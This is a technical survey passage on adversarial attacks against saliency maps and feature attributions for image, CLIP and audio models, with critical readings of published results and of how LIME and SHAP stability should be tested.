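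The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of image size, because the network and the cutoff for overlap also differed. Overlap was measured on the top 100 pixels for CIFAR-10, about 10 percent of the image, and on the top 1,000 for ImageNet, about 2 percent, so two unrelated maps would overlap more on CIFAR-10 by chance.

### What noise does without an adversary

As a noise control, Ghorbani and colleagues randomly moved every pixel up or down by the full budget. With a budget of 8 levels, the top 1,000 pixels before and after adding noise overlapped by less than 30 percent on average for all three attribution methods. An attack with this budget could therefore lower the average overlap by at most 30 percentage points more than noise did.

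The results are different when measured by the shift in the map's center of mass. Noise changed importance in small areas but did not substantially change the map's overall shape, whereas the center-of-mass attack moved the bright area elsewhere. Ghorbani and colleagues judged subjectively that, of their three scores, the center shift corresponded best to how different two maps looked.

Noise can thoroughly reorder the pixels while barely moving the center because independent changes cancel out in an average. In an extreme case, if every score in a 227-by-227 map is redrawn at random from one exponential distribution, the old and new maps share only about 2 percent of their top 1,000 pixels, but the center typically moves by about half a pixel. To move it much further, many pixels on one side of the image have to lose importance together while pixels on the other side gain it, which is very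 unlikely to happen with random noise.

For SqueezeNet, the individual top pixels of a saliency map are unreliable even without an attack, while the part of the photograph that the map highlights is unreliable mainly under attack.

The effect of noise on a saliency map also depends on the model, its training and the data. In the flower experiment by Kamath and colleagues, the same noise of 8 levels left an overlap of 0.82. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that models trained on adversarial examples give more stable maps under Gaussian noise than normally trained models.

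### Newer convolutional networks

Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, adapted Ghorbani's released code and ran the top-k attack on ResNet-50, a much deeper convolutional network than SqueezeNet. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, 50 steps per attack and budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels. For each score they reported the area under a curve across the budgets on a logarithmic scale. Dividing by 3, the width of that scale, turns the areas into averages:

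| Attribution method | Top-1,000 score | Spearman correlation | Cosine distance | Center shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 7.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 4.7 |
| SmoothGrad times input | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 3.2 |

Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, so lower values mean a more stable map. The top-1,000 score is harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues describe it as the intersection of the two sets of top pixels, but their formula adds up the new map's scores on the old map's top pixels. The score may therefore not be comparable with the overlaps from SqueezeNet.

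Integrated gradients were again harder to attack than the simpler gradient method on all four scores. The same held on CIFAR-10 and on a set of 64-by-64 flower photographs, both tested with the smaller ResNet-20. The one exception was the center shift on CIFAR-10, which was slightly larger for integrated gradients. SmoothGrad was the most stable of the three methods on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 it did worse than integrated gradients on the top-k score and rank correlation.

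The smaller effect on small images only partly carried over. For gradient times input, the average cosine distance was 0.23 on CIFAR-10, 0.18 on the flowers and 0.31 on ImageNet. ImageNet maps therefore changed most, but the flower maps changed less than those for CIFAR-10, which has the smallest images. By the top-k score, where lower means more change, CIFAR-10 maps changed more than ImageNet maps, at 0.17 and 0.24.

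Wang and colleagues also tested whether a perturbation made for one kind of map would damage another. On 200 ImageNet photographs, they attacked only the gradient-based map, using a targeted attack by Dombrowski and colleagues, and then computed the other maps for the altered images. Integrated gradients changed more than SmoothGrad did. An attacker can therefore disrupt integrated gradients by attacking the gradient-based map, which takes less computation, and may not need to know which of the two an analyst will look at.

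### Vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses attention weights to set how much information each patch takes from the others. Mehrpanah and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 and one such transformer, ViT-B/16. They trained both models from scratch on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and tested 500 images for each.

Their score is the distance between the two maps after scaling each to length 1. It is 0 for identical maps, 1.41 for maps with no features in common and 2 for exact opposites. These are the averages for the normally trained models, under attack and under random perturbation:

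| Attribution method | ResNet-50, attack | ResNet-50, noise | ViT-B/16, attack | ViT-B/16, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

On ResNet-50, the attack changed the plain gradient map much more than noise did, which matches the older result. The contrast was sharper for Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse map from one of the network's late layers. The attack changed this map, while noise barely affected it. This fits the SqueezeNet finding that noise disturbs fine detail while an adversary can move whole regions.

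In two other ResNet-50 rows, noise changed gradient times input and integrated gradients about twice as much as the attack did. These results look wrong for a worst-case test, because a thorough search can't do worse than random changes of the same size. Either the attack was weak on these maps or the noise was larger. A weak attack is plausible because it took only ten steps. The low attack scores in these rows are therefore poor evidence of stability. Under noise, integrated gradients were nearly as unstable as the plain gradient.

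On the transformer, the attack changed every map in the table more than noise did, and integrated gradients were more stable than the plain gradient by both measures. Under attack, DeepLIFT was as stable as integrated gradients or more stable on both networks, and also on four smaller models that Mehrpanah and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, two sets of small photographs. On all six models, integrated gradients still changed less than the plain gradient.

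The transformer's maps hardly changed in absolute terms, since a distance of 0.11 corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.994. But the perturbation was limited to a Euclidean distance of 1 after standardizing the pixel values, or about 0.003 standard deviations per value if spread evenly. This is far less than 8 brightness levels, so the result does not show that the transformer would withstand the original attack.

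Transformers also weren't consistently more stable than convolutional networks. On STL-10, the plain gradient's score was 0.69 for a small transformer and 0.27 for ResNet-34. Mehrpanah and colleagues blame the small training set, on which transformers do not converge reliably. Training also made a large difference on Imagenette, where a higher learning rate lowered ResNet-50's score from 0.61 to 0.10.

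The test also did not require the predicted label to stay the same. Mehrpanah and colleagues only subtracted a penalty for changes in the log-probabilities, with a weight of 0.0001. A change of 10 in the log-probabilities would lower the attack's score by only 0.001, on a scale that runs to 2. The transformers had ReLU units, whereas standard ones use a smooth alternative called GELU, so an attack on a standard vision transformer would not need the softplus substitution.

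*eXIAA* (2025) attacks saliency maps for ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. For each photograph, it takes the three images that score highest for the model's second-choice class and adds their features to the photograph. The attack changed ViT-B/16's confidence less than ResNet-18's. Because the added features come from a competing class, some of the change in the map may reflect real new evidence in the image.

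Transformers also allow saliency maps built from attention weights, which the 2017 experiments did not cover. Mehrpanah and colleagues attacked five versions of these maps. With standard attention, the average scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.19 on Imagenette and from 0.59 to 1.01 on CIFAR-10, so here the maps were less stable for the smaller images. These attacks used 50 larger steps, so the scores can't be compared directly with those for the gradient-based maps.

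## Targeted attacks on image and audio saliency maps

A map the attacker chose in advance could do more harm than a scrambled one, because a viewer may distrust a scrambled map but accept a tidy one that highlights the wrong object.

The region-directed attack by Ghorbani and colleagues uses the same algorithm as their untargeted attacks but maximizes a different quantity:

$$D_{\text{region}}(x_t, x) = \sum_{i \in A} I(x)_i$$

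$A$ is the set of pixels the attacker wants the map to highlight. Because the map sums to 1, $D$ is the share of total importance inside $A$. For the truck photograph, they outlined the cloud with SLIC, an algorithm that groups neighboring pixels of similar color. In other examples, the attack moved the highlight from one object to another.

They reported no average result for this attack, saying that each image needs its own target region. But a tester could choose the regions by a fixed rule, such as picking a random SLIC segment outside the brightest part of the map, and then average their share of the saliency before and after the attack. The published examples show that the attack can work within 8 brightness levels, but not how often it does. The objective also constrains only the target region's share, so if that rises from 5 to 30 percent, the other 70 percent can fall anywhere else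 in the map.

### Copying the map of another image

Dombrowski and colleagues specify the entire target map instead of a region. In one example, they altered a photograph of a dog until its map resembled the map of a cat photograph. Their loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h(x_{\text{adv}}) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\, \|g(x_{\text{adv}}) - g(x)\|^2$$

Here $h$ is the map, $h^t$ is the target, and $g$ is the vector of the model's outputs for all classes. The first term penalizes differences between the map and the target, and the second penalizes changes in the outputs. Gradient descent adjusts the pixels to lower the loss, and after each step the algorithm resets any brightness value outside the valid range to the nearest valid one.

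The weight $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two terms. If it is too small, the prediction drifts, and if it is too large, the map hardly moves. The ImageNet experiments multiplied the map term by $10^{11}$ and the second term by $10^6$, so $\gamma$ was effectively $10^{-5}$. The first multiplier is so large because the map's scores are so small. A 224-by-224 map that sums to 1 has an average score of about 0.00002, so squared differences between two maps are often below $10^{-9}$ per pixel. The CIFAR-10 experiments, whose images have 1,024 pixels instead of 50,176, used $10^7$ and $10^2$. The supplement describes the second weight as applying to the images, which conflicts with the loss above, so anyone repeating the test should check the reference implementation.

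Neither term penalizes changes to the image. The perturbation stays small because the search starts at the original photograph and stops after a limited number of steps, typically 1,500. Dombrowski and colleagues measure the size of the change afterward, so their results don't correspond to a fixed limit such as 8 levels.

Like the untargeted attack, this one replaces each ReLU with softplus while it searches. It also sharpens the softplus gradually, raising $\beta$ from 10 to 100 over the $T$ steps:

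$$\beta(t) = 10 \cdot \left(\frac{100}{10}\right)^{t/T}$$

Halfway through, $\beta$ is about 32. The search therefore ends on a closer approximation of the original ReLU network than it started with. Dombrowski and colleagues found that this schedule helped slightly but wasn't essential. They did not use it for LRP because LRP's propagation rules don't depend explicitly on the second derivative of the ReLU. They scored every finished image on the original network.

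The main test used VGG-16, an older convolutional network, and 100 randomly chosen pairs of ImageNet photographs for each of six attribution methods: gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, LRP, guided backpropagation and pattern attribution. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works backward through the network, while pattern attribution multiplies the weights by learned patterns. The attack altered one photograph in each pair to make its saliency map match the other's. For all six methods, the new maps closely resembled their targets and the altered photographs closely resembled the originals, as measured by SSIM, Pearson correlation and mean squared error.

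No image changed class, and the median change in the output vector was on the order of 0.001. A change of 0.001 in the vector means that no class probability moved by more than 0.001. This is a much stricter test than keeping the label, but it can miss changes in the logits when the model is very confident. For example, if the logit of a class with probability 0.9999 falls by 2 and the other logits stay fixed, the probability falls by less than 0.001. In the runs on other networks, the attack avoided this problem by holding the logits approximately constant.

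In those runs, the attacked gradient maps on ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121 matched their targets about as well as those on VGG-16. DenseNet-121 needed a sharper softplus, with $\beta$ rising from 30 to 300, because at lower values the smooth copy's map did not resemble the real network's. The attack also worked on LRP maps for a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, although the evidence shown is two example images.

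### How arbitrary the target can be

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that an attacker can change a saliency map to match an arbitrary target, but every target in their systematic test was the map of another ImageNet photograph, made with the same network and attribution method. The network was therefore already known to produce each target map for some realistic image. They also show a different kind of target, an image of the words "this explanation was manipulated", which the attack reproduced legibly. That example makes their conclusion more plausible, but it doesn't give a success rate for unnatural targets such as random noise, an inverted map or a single bright corner.

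Some models cannot produce certain target maps. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so no perturbation can change its gradient map. A model that outputs the maximum of two features has only two gradient maps when the features are unequal, (1, 0) and (0, 1), so an attacker can swap them but can't produce (0.5, 0.5). Large networks are much less constrained. A 224-by-224 color photograph has 150,528 adjustable brightness values, three times the number of scores in the target map, so a match may be possible, but there is no guarantee that one exists close to the original image.

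The attribution method can also limit which targets an attacker can reach. Gradient times input gives a black pixel a score of zero. If the attacker can brighten that pixel by only 8 levels, its gradient must be about 32 times as large as a white pixel's to get the same score, so a target that highlights a black background may be much harder to reach than one that highlights a bright object.

A claim that an attack can produce arbitrary target maps also needs a limit on the size of the perturbation, because without one the attacker could gradually replace the dog photograph with the cat photograph. The output term discourages this by penalizing changes to the class probabilities, but it doesn't limit visible changes that the model ignores. A useful test would fix the size limit, sample several kinds of target, and report how closely the saliency map matched each one.

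It would also report how similar the original map was to the target before the attack. Photographs often have their main object near the center, so two unrelated maps can already be substantially correlated. If an attack ends with a correlation of 0.8, that is a small improvement from 0.7, but from 0 it means the attacker controls most of the map. Random noise is a less plausible explanation here than in untargeted attacks, since it is unlikely to move a map toward a particular target.

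### Searching without the model's gradients

The attacks described so far need the network's weights because they differentiate the saliency map with respect to the pixels. *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper, 2022) presents AttaXAI, an attack that needs only the model's output and the saliency map for each image it submits. It searches with an evolution strategy, which repeatedly tries random variations and moves toward the better ones.

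The loss is almost the same as in the attack by Dombrowski and colleagues. Each round works as follows:

1. Draw $\lambda$ variations $z_1, \dots, z_\lambda$ of the current image by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Submit each variation and compute its loss from the returned output and map.
3. Estimate the gradient of the average loss as $\frac{1}{\lambda \sigma^2}\sum_k \mathcal{L}(z_k)\,(z_k - x)$, where $x$ is the current image.
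4. Move the image in the direction that lowers the loss, adjust $\sigma$, and repeat.

This also avoids the zero second derivative of ReLU networks. As in SmoothGrad, the noisy copies can fall on both sides of a border between linear regions, so their average changes smoothly with the input.

Vitrack Tamam and colleagues allowed 50,000 queries per image and tested 100 random image pairs for each combination of network, dataset and attribution method. The five methods were gradient, gradient times input, guided backpropagation, LRP and DeepLIFT. The label stayed the same for every image the attack generated. The table gives mean squared errors. "Map error" is the distance from the target map, and "image error" is the distance from the original photograph.

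| Network and dataset | Map error, 10,000 queries | Map error, 50,000 queries | Image error, 10,000 queries | Image error, 50,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.010 | 0.034 |
| MobileNet, CIFAR-100 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.010 | 0.034 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.010 | 0.033 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.010 | 0.033 |

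The original table lists the last image error as 3.3 × 10⁻⁷. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the error at 40,000 queries was already 0.027.

The additional 40,000 queries lowered the map error by a quarter to a third but more than tripled the image error. Many runs stopped getting closer to the target after about 25,000 queries. The loss has no term that limits changes to the photograph, so continuing the search can make the perturbation more visible for little benefit.

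The perturbation's visibility depends on the scale of the pixel values. On a scale from 0 to 1, a mean squared error of 0.033 corresponds to a typical change of about 46 brightness levels, which would be easy to see. If the error was measured on standardized pixel values, which pre-trained networks usually take as input, the typical change is closer to 10 levels. The perturbation may then be faint, as the paper describes it, but it probably still exceeds the 8-level limit that Ghorbani and colleagues used.

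The tiny map errors are also hard to interpret without a comparison. Dombrowski and colleagues, whose ImageNet weights AttaXAI reuses, use maps that sum to 1. If AttaXAI's maps do too, two unrelated 224-by-224 maps with exponentially distributed scores would differ by about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, nearly the same as the average final error for VGG-16 on ImageNet. For most settings on that network, Vitrack Tamam and colleagues report errors of around 10⁻¹⁰ for every method except guided backpropagation, and errors that small suggest a real match. Guided backpropagation's error was about ten times higher, so those maps may not have come close to their targets. The researchers also note that a smaller distance did not always make an attack look more convincing.

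They conclude that the plain gradient is the least robust method and guided backpropagation the most robust. But on Inception-v3, guided backpropagation was among the easiest methods to attack. Mean squared error can also distort the ranking, because a map that concentrates its scores on a few pixels produces a larger error when the attack misses.

An outsider could run AttaXAI only against a service that returns numerical maps and accepts tens of thousands of queries about one image. Returning only the label or limiting queries would block the attack in this form.

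### One blend with a runner-up image

*eXIAA* is untargeted, since it does not aim for a chosen map, but it is a useful comparison with AttaXAI because it also needs only the model's outputs and saliency maps. It makes a single change to the input instead of searching.

The attack draws on a second image, one that scores high for the model's runner-up class. Where the attribution method gives that image its highest positive scores, the attack blends the two images:

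$$\hat{x}_i = (1 - \alpha)\, x_i + \alpha\, \bar{x}_i$$

Here $x$ is the original photograph and $\bar{x}$ is the second image. The tests varied $\alpha$ from 0.03 to 0.15 and blended between 1 and 80 percent of the positively scored positions. The single step takes more than one query, because the attacker has to run the model on many candidate images to find a high-confidence one. But the attacker can do this search once per class and reuse the result for later photographs, so each new attack still takes far fewer than 50,000 queries.

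*eXIAA* measures the effect by summing the absolute differences between the old and new maps and dividing by the total of the old map. The table shows this change for DeepLIFT SHAP maps, which average DeepLIFT scores over several reference inputs, at the weakest blend of $\alpha = 0.03$. The noise columns show the change under Gaussian noise at the same settings.

| Positions blended | ResNet-18, attack | ResNet-18, noise | ViT-B/16, attack | ViT-B/16, noise |
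|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.5% | 15.1% | 25.9% | 11.0% |
| 5% | 27.2% | 29.1% | 54.2% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 49.0% | 41.9% | 88.6% | 41.1% |
| 80% | 67.4% | 53.5% | 120.5% | 59.0% |

On the transformer, the attack changed the map about twice as much as noise did. On ResNet-18, noise changed the map more than the attack did when the attack blended 5 percent of positions or fewer, at every value of $\alpha$ tested. The paper's general claim that the attack significantly outperforms noise doesn't hold for these settings, which alter the fewest pixels. The attacks in the table changed the model's confidence by 0.3 to 2.5 percentage points.

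The percentages also include changes in a map's overall scale, so some of the effect on the transformer may not be a change in which pixels matter.

*eXIAA* describes its altered images as indistinguishable from the originals to the human eye, but also says that its range of $\alpha$ includes perturbations that are "quite visible". At $\alpha = 0.03$, brightness values can change by at most 7.7 levels, which is within the usual budget of 8. The maximum rises to 15 levels at $\alpha = 0.06$ and 38 at $\alpha = 0.15$.

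The pattern also affects visibility, because blending in the most important parts of another object can leave a faint ghost of it. Blending every pixel of a flat window of sky with a strongly textured object (standard deviation 0.2) lowers the window's SSIM to about 0.96 at $\alpha = 0.03$, 0.86 at 0.06 and 0.5 at 0.15. An average over the whole photograph could hide such a drop. *eXIAA* checks visibility with SSIM, and by that measure its images were slightly less similar to the originals than the noisy images were. The weakest blends are probably hard to notice, but supporting the stronger claim would require a test with viewers.

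### Targets chosen in words

An attacker can describe the target in words when attacking CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP divides an image into patches and represents each patch and a text prompt as vectors. A heatmap for the prompt "bench" shows how similar each patch's vector is to the prompt's vector.

*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) presents X-Shift, an attack on these heatmaps. In one example, it redirects the heatmap toward "ground" while CLIP still labels the photograph "bench". The loss raises the similarity between selected patches and the target prompt, lowers it for the other patches, and penalizes changes to the label. The paper describes the attack as needing no access to the model's parameters, but it uses the model's gradients, which an attacker would ordinarily get from a local copy.

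The measure of success for X-Shift is the number of top patches that two heatmaps share, divided by the number that appear in either. On ImageNet, this ratio was between 0.45 and 0.55 across three versions of CLIP, and on Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, it was between 0.73 and 0.87. The ratio is lower than the equivalent top-k overlap, so 0.45 means that 62 percent of the top patches remained in the top set, and 0.87 means that 93 percent did. X-Shift therefore moved a substantial part of the ImageNet heatmaps but left most of the Flickr30k heatmaps intact. The ratio doesn't measure whether the highlight reached the area the attacker wanted.

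There is only weak evidence that the steering part of the loss causes the change. When Babadi and Karimipour removed the main steering term, the ratio fell from 0.79 to 0.72, which means that the heatmap moved more, but they interpret the result as showing that it barely moved. The reduced loss also still contained a term that favors the target prompt, so the experiment doesn't cleanly isolate steering.

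X-Shift changed class probabilities by at most 0.004 on average in the main experiment, but changes this small don't guarantee that the label stayed the same. In a separate comparison, ordinary adversarial attacks sometimes flipped CLIP's label while changing no probability by more than 0.0014. A tester therefore has to check the label directly. Direct label checks in that comparison showed that X-Shift preserved the label with a limit of 4 brightness levels.

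*Manipulating the Mind's Eye* (Zheng, Li and Liu, 2026) presents A-SAGE, which also steers a transformer's attention map toward a target but changes the prediction too.

### Chest X-rays and audio

Targeted perturbations of chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public dataset, also moved saliency maps toward chosen explanations without changing the model's predictions. The clinical importance of such an attack depends on where the new highlight falls. A radiologist would dismiss a bright patch outside the body but might investigate one over the wrong part of a lung. A clinical test should therefore use plausible anatomical targets and measure how much of the saliency falls on them.

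For sound, the attacker needs a different definition of a small change. A loud sound can hide a quieter one at a nearby frequency, an effect called masking, so an addition that is inaudible in a rock song might be obvious in a quiet piano piece. Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026), in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, use this effect to attack models that detect AI-generated songs. Their loss has three terms:

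$$\mathcal{L}(\delta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{explain}}(\delta) + \lambda_{\text{aud}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{audibility}}(\delta) + \lambda_{\text{pred}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}(\delta)$$

The first term lowers the cosine similarity between the old and new maps. The second penalizes any part of the added sound louder than the masking threshold at its frequency, and the third penalizes changes to the prediction. A separate hard limit caps the amplitude of the added sound.

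This masking attack is untargeted, because it only pushes the new map away from the old one. Kitłowski and colleagues compared it with an adapted version of X-Shift, a targeted attack that directs importance toward a chosen, irrelevant region of the recording's time-frequency image. They also ran PGD, a standard attack that limits the perturbation's amplitude but does not account for human hearing. They tested all three attacks on 100 recordings and three models, and examined Grad-CAM and LRP maps.

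They estimated sound quality with six automatic measures. PESQ and STOI were designed for speech, so PEAQ, which was designed for audio in general, seems more relevant for songs. It runs from 0 (no audible difference) to −4 (very annoying). These are the median scores:

| Model | Masking attack | Adapted X-Shift | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AST | −2.00 | −1.80 | −3.39 |
| SpecTTTra | −2.55 | −2.10 | −3.39 |
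| VGGish | −0.41 | −2.16 | −3.37 |

On the usual PEAQ scale, −1 means audible but not annoying and −2 means slightly annoying. By this measure, the masking attack was close to inaudible only on VGGish, a convolutional network. On the two transformers, AST and SpecTTTra, its changes would be audible, and the adapted X-Shift scored slightly better. Other measures were more favorable, including ViSQOL, which runs from 1 to 5. The masking attack's ViSQOL scores were 4.64 on AST, 4.15 on SpecTTTra and 4.89 on VGGish. Because the automatic measures give different results, a listening test is needed to check the claim that the perturbations are inaudible.

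Kitłowski and colleagues score each attacked recording by multiplying the change in its saliency map by its sound quality, and give it a zero if the label changed. They rank the nine combinations of model and attack, where a lower rank means greater vulnerability. AST had an average rank of 3.00, VGGish 4.17 and SpecTTTra 7.83. Among the attacks, masking averaged 4.17, PGD 5.00 and the adapted X-Shift 5.83.

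These ranks don't show how far the maps moved, and an attack that sounds better can outrank one that changes the map more. An attack that changes a map by 0.5 at a quality of 0.9 scores 0.45, while one that changes it by 0.6 at a quality of 0.7 scores 0.42. The masking attack may therefore rank first partly because it sounds better than PGD. For the targeted attack, it would be more informative to report the share of importance inside the chosen region before and after the attack, which was also missing for the truck and the cloud.

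Recordings with energy spread over a wide range of frequencies, such as rock and electronic music, were the easiest to attack. The hardest had frequent silences and large differences in loudness, as in classical and acoustic music. Kitłowski and colleagues suggest that dense music masks more added sound, so an attacker can change it more without listeners noticing. If so, a detector's maps could look stable in a test on quiet recordings and still be easy to manipulate on loud ones.

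## Testing LIME and SHAP explanations

Because LIME and SHAP need only the model's outputs on altered copies of the input, they also work on models without useful gradients, such as decision trees. But both methods usually pick the altered copies at random, so their scores can change between two runs on the same input. A stability test has to separate this random variation from the effect of changing the input.

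### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed explaining a prediction with a simple linear model that imitates the original model near one input. For a photograph, LIME works as follows:

1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighboring pixels.
2. Make many copies of the image, each with a random selection of patches grayed out.
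3. Run the model on every copy and record the probability of the class.
4. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from which patches are present.

The coefficients of the linear model are the scores. In symbols, LIME looks for the coefficients $w$ that minimize

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - w \cdot z'\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

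Here $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ marks each of its patches as 1 (present) or 0 (grayed out), and $D$ is a distance. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues first select a few patches with Lasso, a regression that sets weak coefficients to zero.

### How SHAP works

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Imagine that all features start out absent and then arrive one at a time in a random order. Each feature gets credit for the change in the model's output when it arrives, and its Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders:

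$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present, and the fraction is the probability that exactly those features arrive before feature $i$.

Most models can't run with features missing, so SHAP has to fill them in. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, describe three common ways to do this. The first uses fixed values, such as zeros. Marginal removal averages the model's output over values from a background dataset. Conditional removal averages it only over values that are plausible given the features still present.

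Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for all $2^d$ subsets of $d$ features, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. KernelSHAP therefore samples subsets and fits a weighted linear model, much as LIME does. Its weights would make the coefficients equal the Shapley values if it used every subset. TreeSHAP avoids this sampling for decision trees.

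### Shapley values for the maximum of two features

The model $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has only four subsets, so the Shapley values are easy to compute exactly. With absent features set to zero, the outputs are:

| Features present | Output at (1.00, 0.99) | Output at (0.99, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| $x_2$ only | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At (1.00, 0.99), $x_1$ adds 1.00 if it arrives first and 0.01 if it arrives second. $x_2$ adds 0.99 if it arrives first and nothing if it arrives second. The averages are

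$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1.00 + 0.01) = 0.505, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.99 + 0) = 0.495$$

At (0.99, 1.00) the scores are (0.495, 0.505). Each score moves by only 0.01, while the gradient flips from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

The scores are steady because each is the average of two credits, one for adding the feature first, while the other feature is still at zero, and one for adding it second. The first credit is close to 1 for both features, regardless of which is larger. The second does depend on which is larger, but it is never more than 0.01 here. Integrated gradients isn't steadied in this way because its path raises both features together.

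Removing features does not by itself make an explanation stable. Leave-one-out, which removes one feature at a time from the full input, gives scores of (0.01, 0) at the first input and (0, 0.01) at the second. Each score also changes by only 0.01, but after scaling to sum to 1, the scores change from (1, 0) to (0, 1), flipping as completely as the gradient.

The Shapley ranking still reverses, because Shapley values treat the two features symmetrically and the larger feature always gets the higher score. The top-1 overlap therefore falls from 1 to 0. The Shapley values would look no more stable than the gradient if a tester reported only this overlap, so the tester should also report the change in the scores.

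Averaging over subsets also can't stabilize the scores of a model that is very steep. Suppose a model outputs 1 if either feature is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. At (0.51, 0.49), the Shapley values are (1, 0), and at (0.49, 0.51) they are (0, 1). The output is 1 at both points, but the output with only $x_1$ present drops from 1 to 0.

### Separating the input from the noise

Even when the model stays the same, LIME or SHAP scores can change because the explained input, the random samples, or the background data changed. In the example of the maximum, replacing the reference (0, 0) with (1, 0) changes the Shapley values at (1.00, 0.99) from (0.505, 0.495) to (0, 0), because the output is already 1 at the new reference and stays 1 when either or both features are set to their explained values. Building models to deceive LIME and SHAP is a separate problem, called model manipulation.

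LIME's explanations of a single prediction can vary between runs, although Ribeiro and colleagues had called the method "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it gives distant samples little weight. *S-LIME* (2021) repeatedly applied LIME to one prediction by a random forest of 500 trees trained on breast cancer data, and even the top three features came out in different orders. It attributes this to the random samples and to Lasso, which can select spurious features. Bansal and colleagues found that LIME's image maps also change with the number of samples, and that using robust models did not consistently make the maps more stable. They suggest this is because those models resist changes to individual pixels but not the removal of whole patches.

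More samples reduce the noise, but slowly. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, prove that for a linear model, LIME's sampling error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ samples, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. Each sample requires a run of the model. *BayLIME* (2020) reports that limiting the number of runs is the best way to speed LIME up, but makes its explanations less consistent.

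Fixing the random seed makes the results repeatable, as *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) recommends. It doesn't make them accurate, because the tester still sees only one random draw. A better test combines fixed seeds with repeated runs:

1. Fix the model, the background data, the bandwidth and the number of samples. For images, also reuse the original's superpixels, since a small change to the pixels could alter the patches.
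2. Explain the original input with, say, 100 different seeds and measure how much the scores vary.
3. Explain the changed input with the same 100 seeds.
4. Compare the difference between the two averages with the variation between seeds.

Suppose a feature's score averages 0.30 on the original input and 0.34 on the changed one, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across seeds. If the runs are independent, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.07, so one pair of runs can't show a change of 0.04. With 100 runs on each input, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.007, which is small enough to detect the change.

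If an attack used a single random seed to search for the changed input, the tester should score the result with new seeds. The search may have found an input where that seed's sampling error is large, rather than one where the explanation really changes.

Lin and colleagues separate the two effects in another way, by plotting the largest change in the scores against the size of the input change and fitting a line. The line's intercept, at zero input change, estimates the sampling noise, and its slope estimates the sensitivity to the input. In their test on simulated data, using more samples to fill in absent features lowered the intercept but didn't affect the slope.

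### Bandwidth and bins in LIME

For tabular data, LIME divides each feature's range into bins (four by default) that hold about equal numbers of training examples. It draws random samples from the bins and codes each value as 1 if it falls in the same bin as the input being explained and 0 otherwise. Its linear model uses only these codes.

Garreau and von Luxburg explain that if the bandwidth is very large, LIME fits the whole model with one linear approximation. If it is very small, only samples from the input's own bins count, and their codes are all 1, so the regression has no differences to explain. They also show that for linear models, some bandwidths make an important feature's score vanish. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) finds that under more general sampling assumptions, the bandwidth doesn't affect the size of a linear model's scores, so this can't happen. But in one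 example, changing the number of bins from four to five brought all the scores close to zero.

Bins can also make the scores jump when the input barely changes. Suppose the model is $f(x) = x$, with $x$ between −10 and 10 and bins that meet at −5, 0 and 5. With one feature, LIME's score is the average output inside the input's bin minus the average output outside it. At $x = -0.01$ the bin runs from −5 to 0, and if the samples spread evenly over each bin, the score is $-2.5 - 0.83 = -3.33$. At $x = 0.01$ it is +3.33. The gradient is 1 at both inputs, and taking more samples wouldn't remove the jump. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* confirms that a score can change sign when the input crosses a bin boundary.

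A tester can check whether LIME's bins are causing the scores to change by moving the input slightly within its bin and then across the nearest boundary. If the scores change only across the boundary, the bins are the likely cause.

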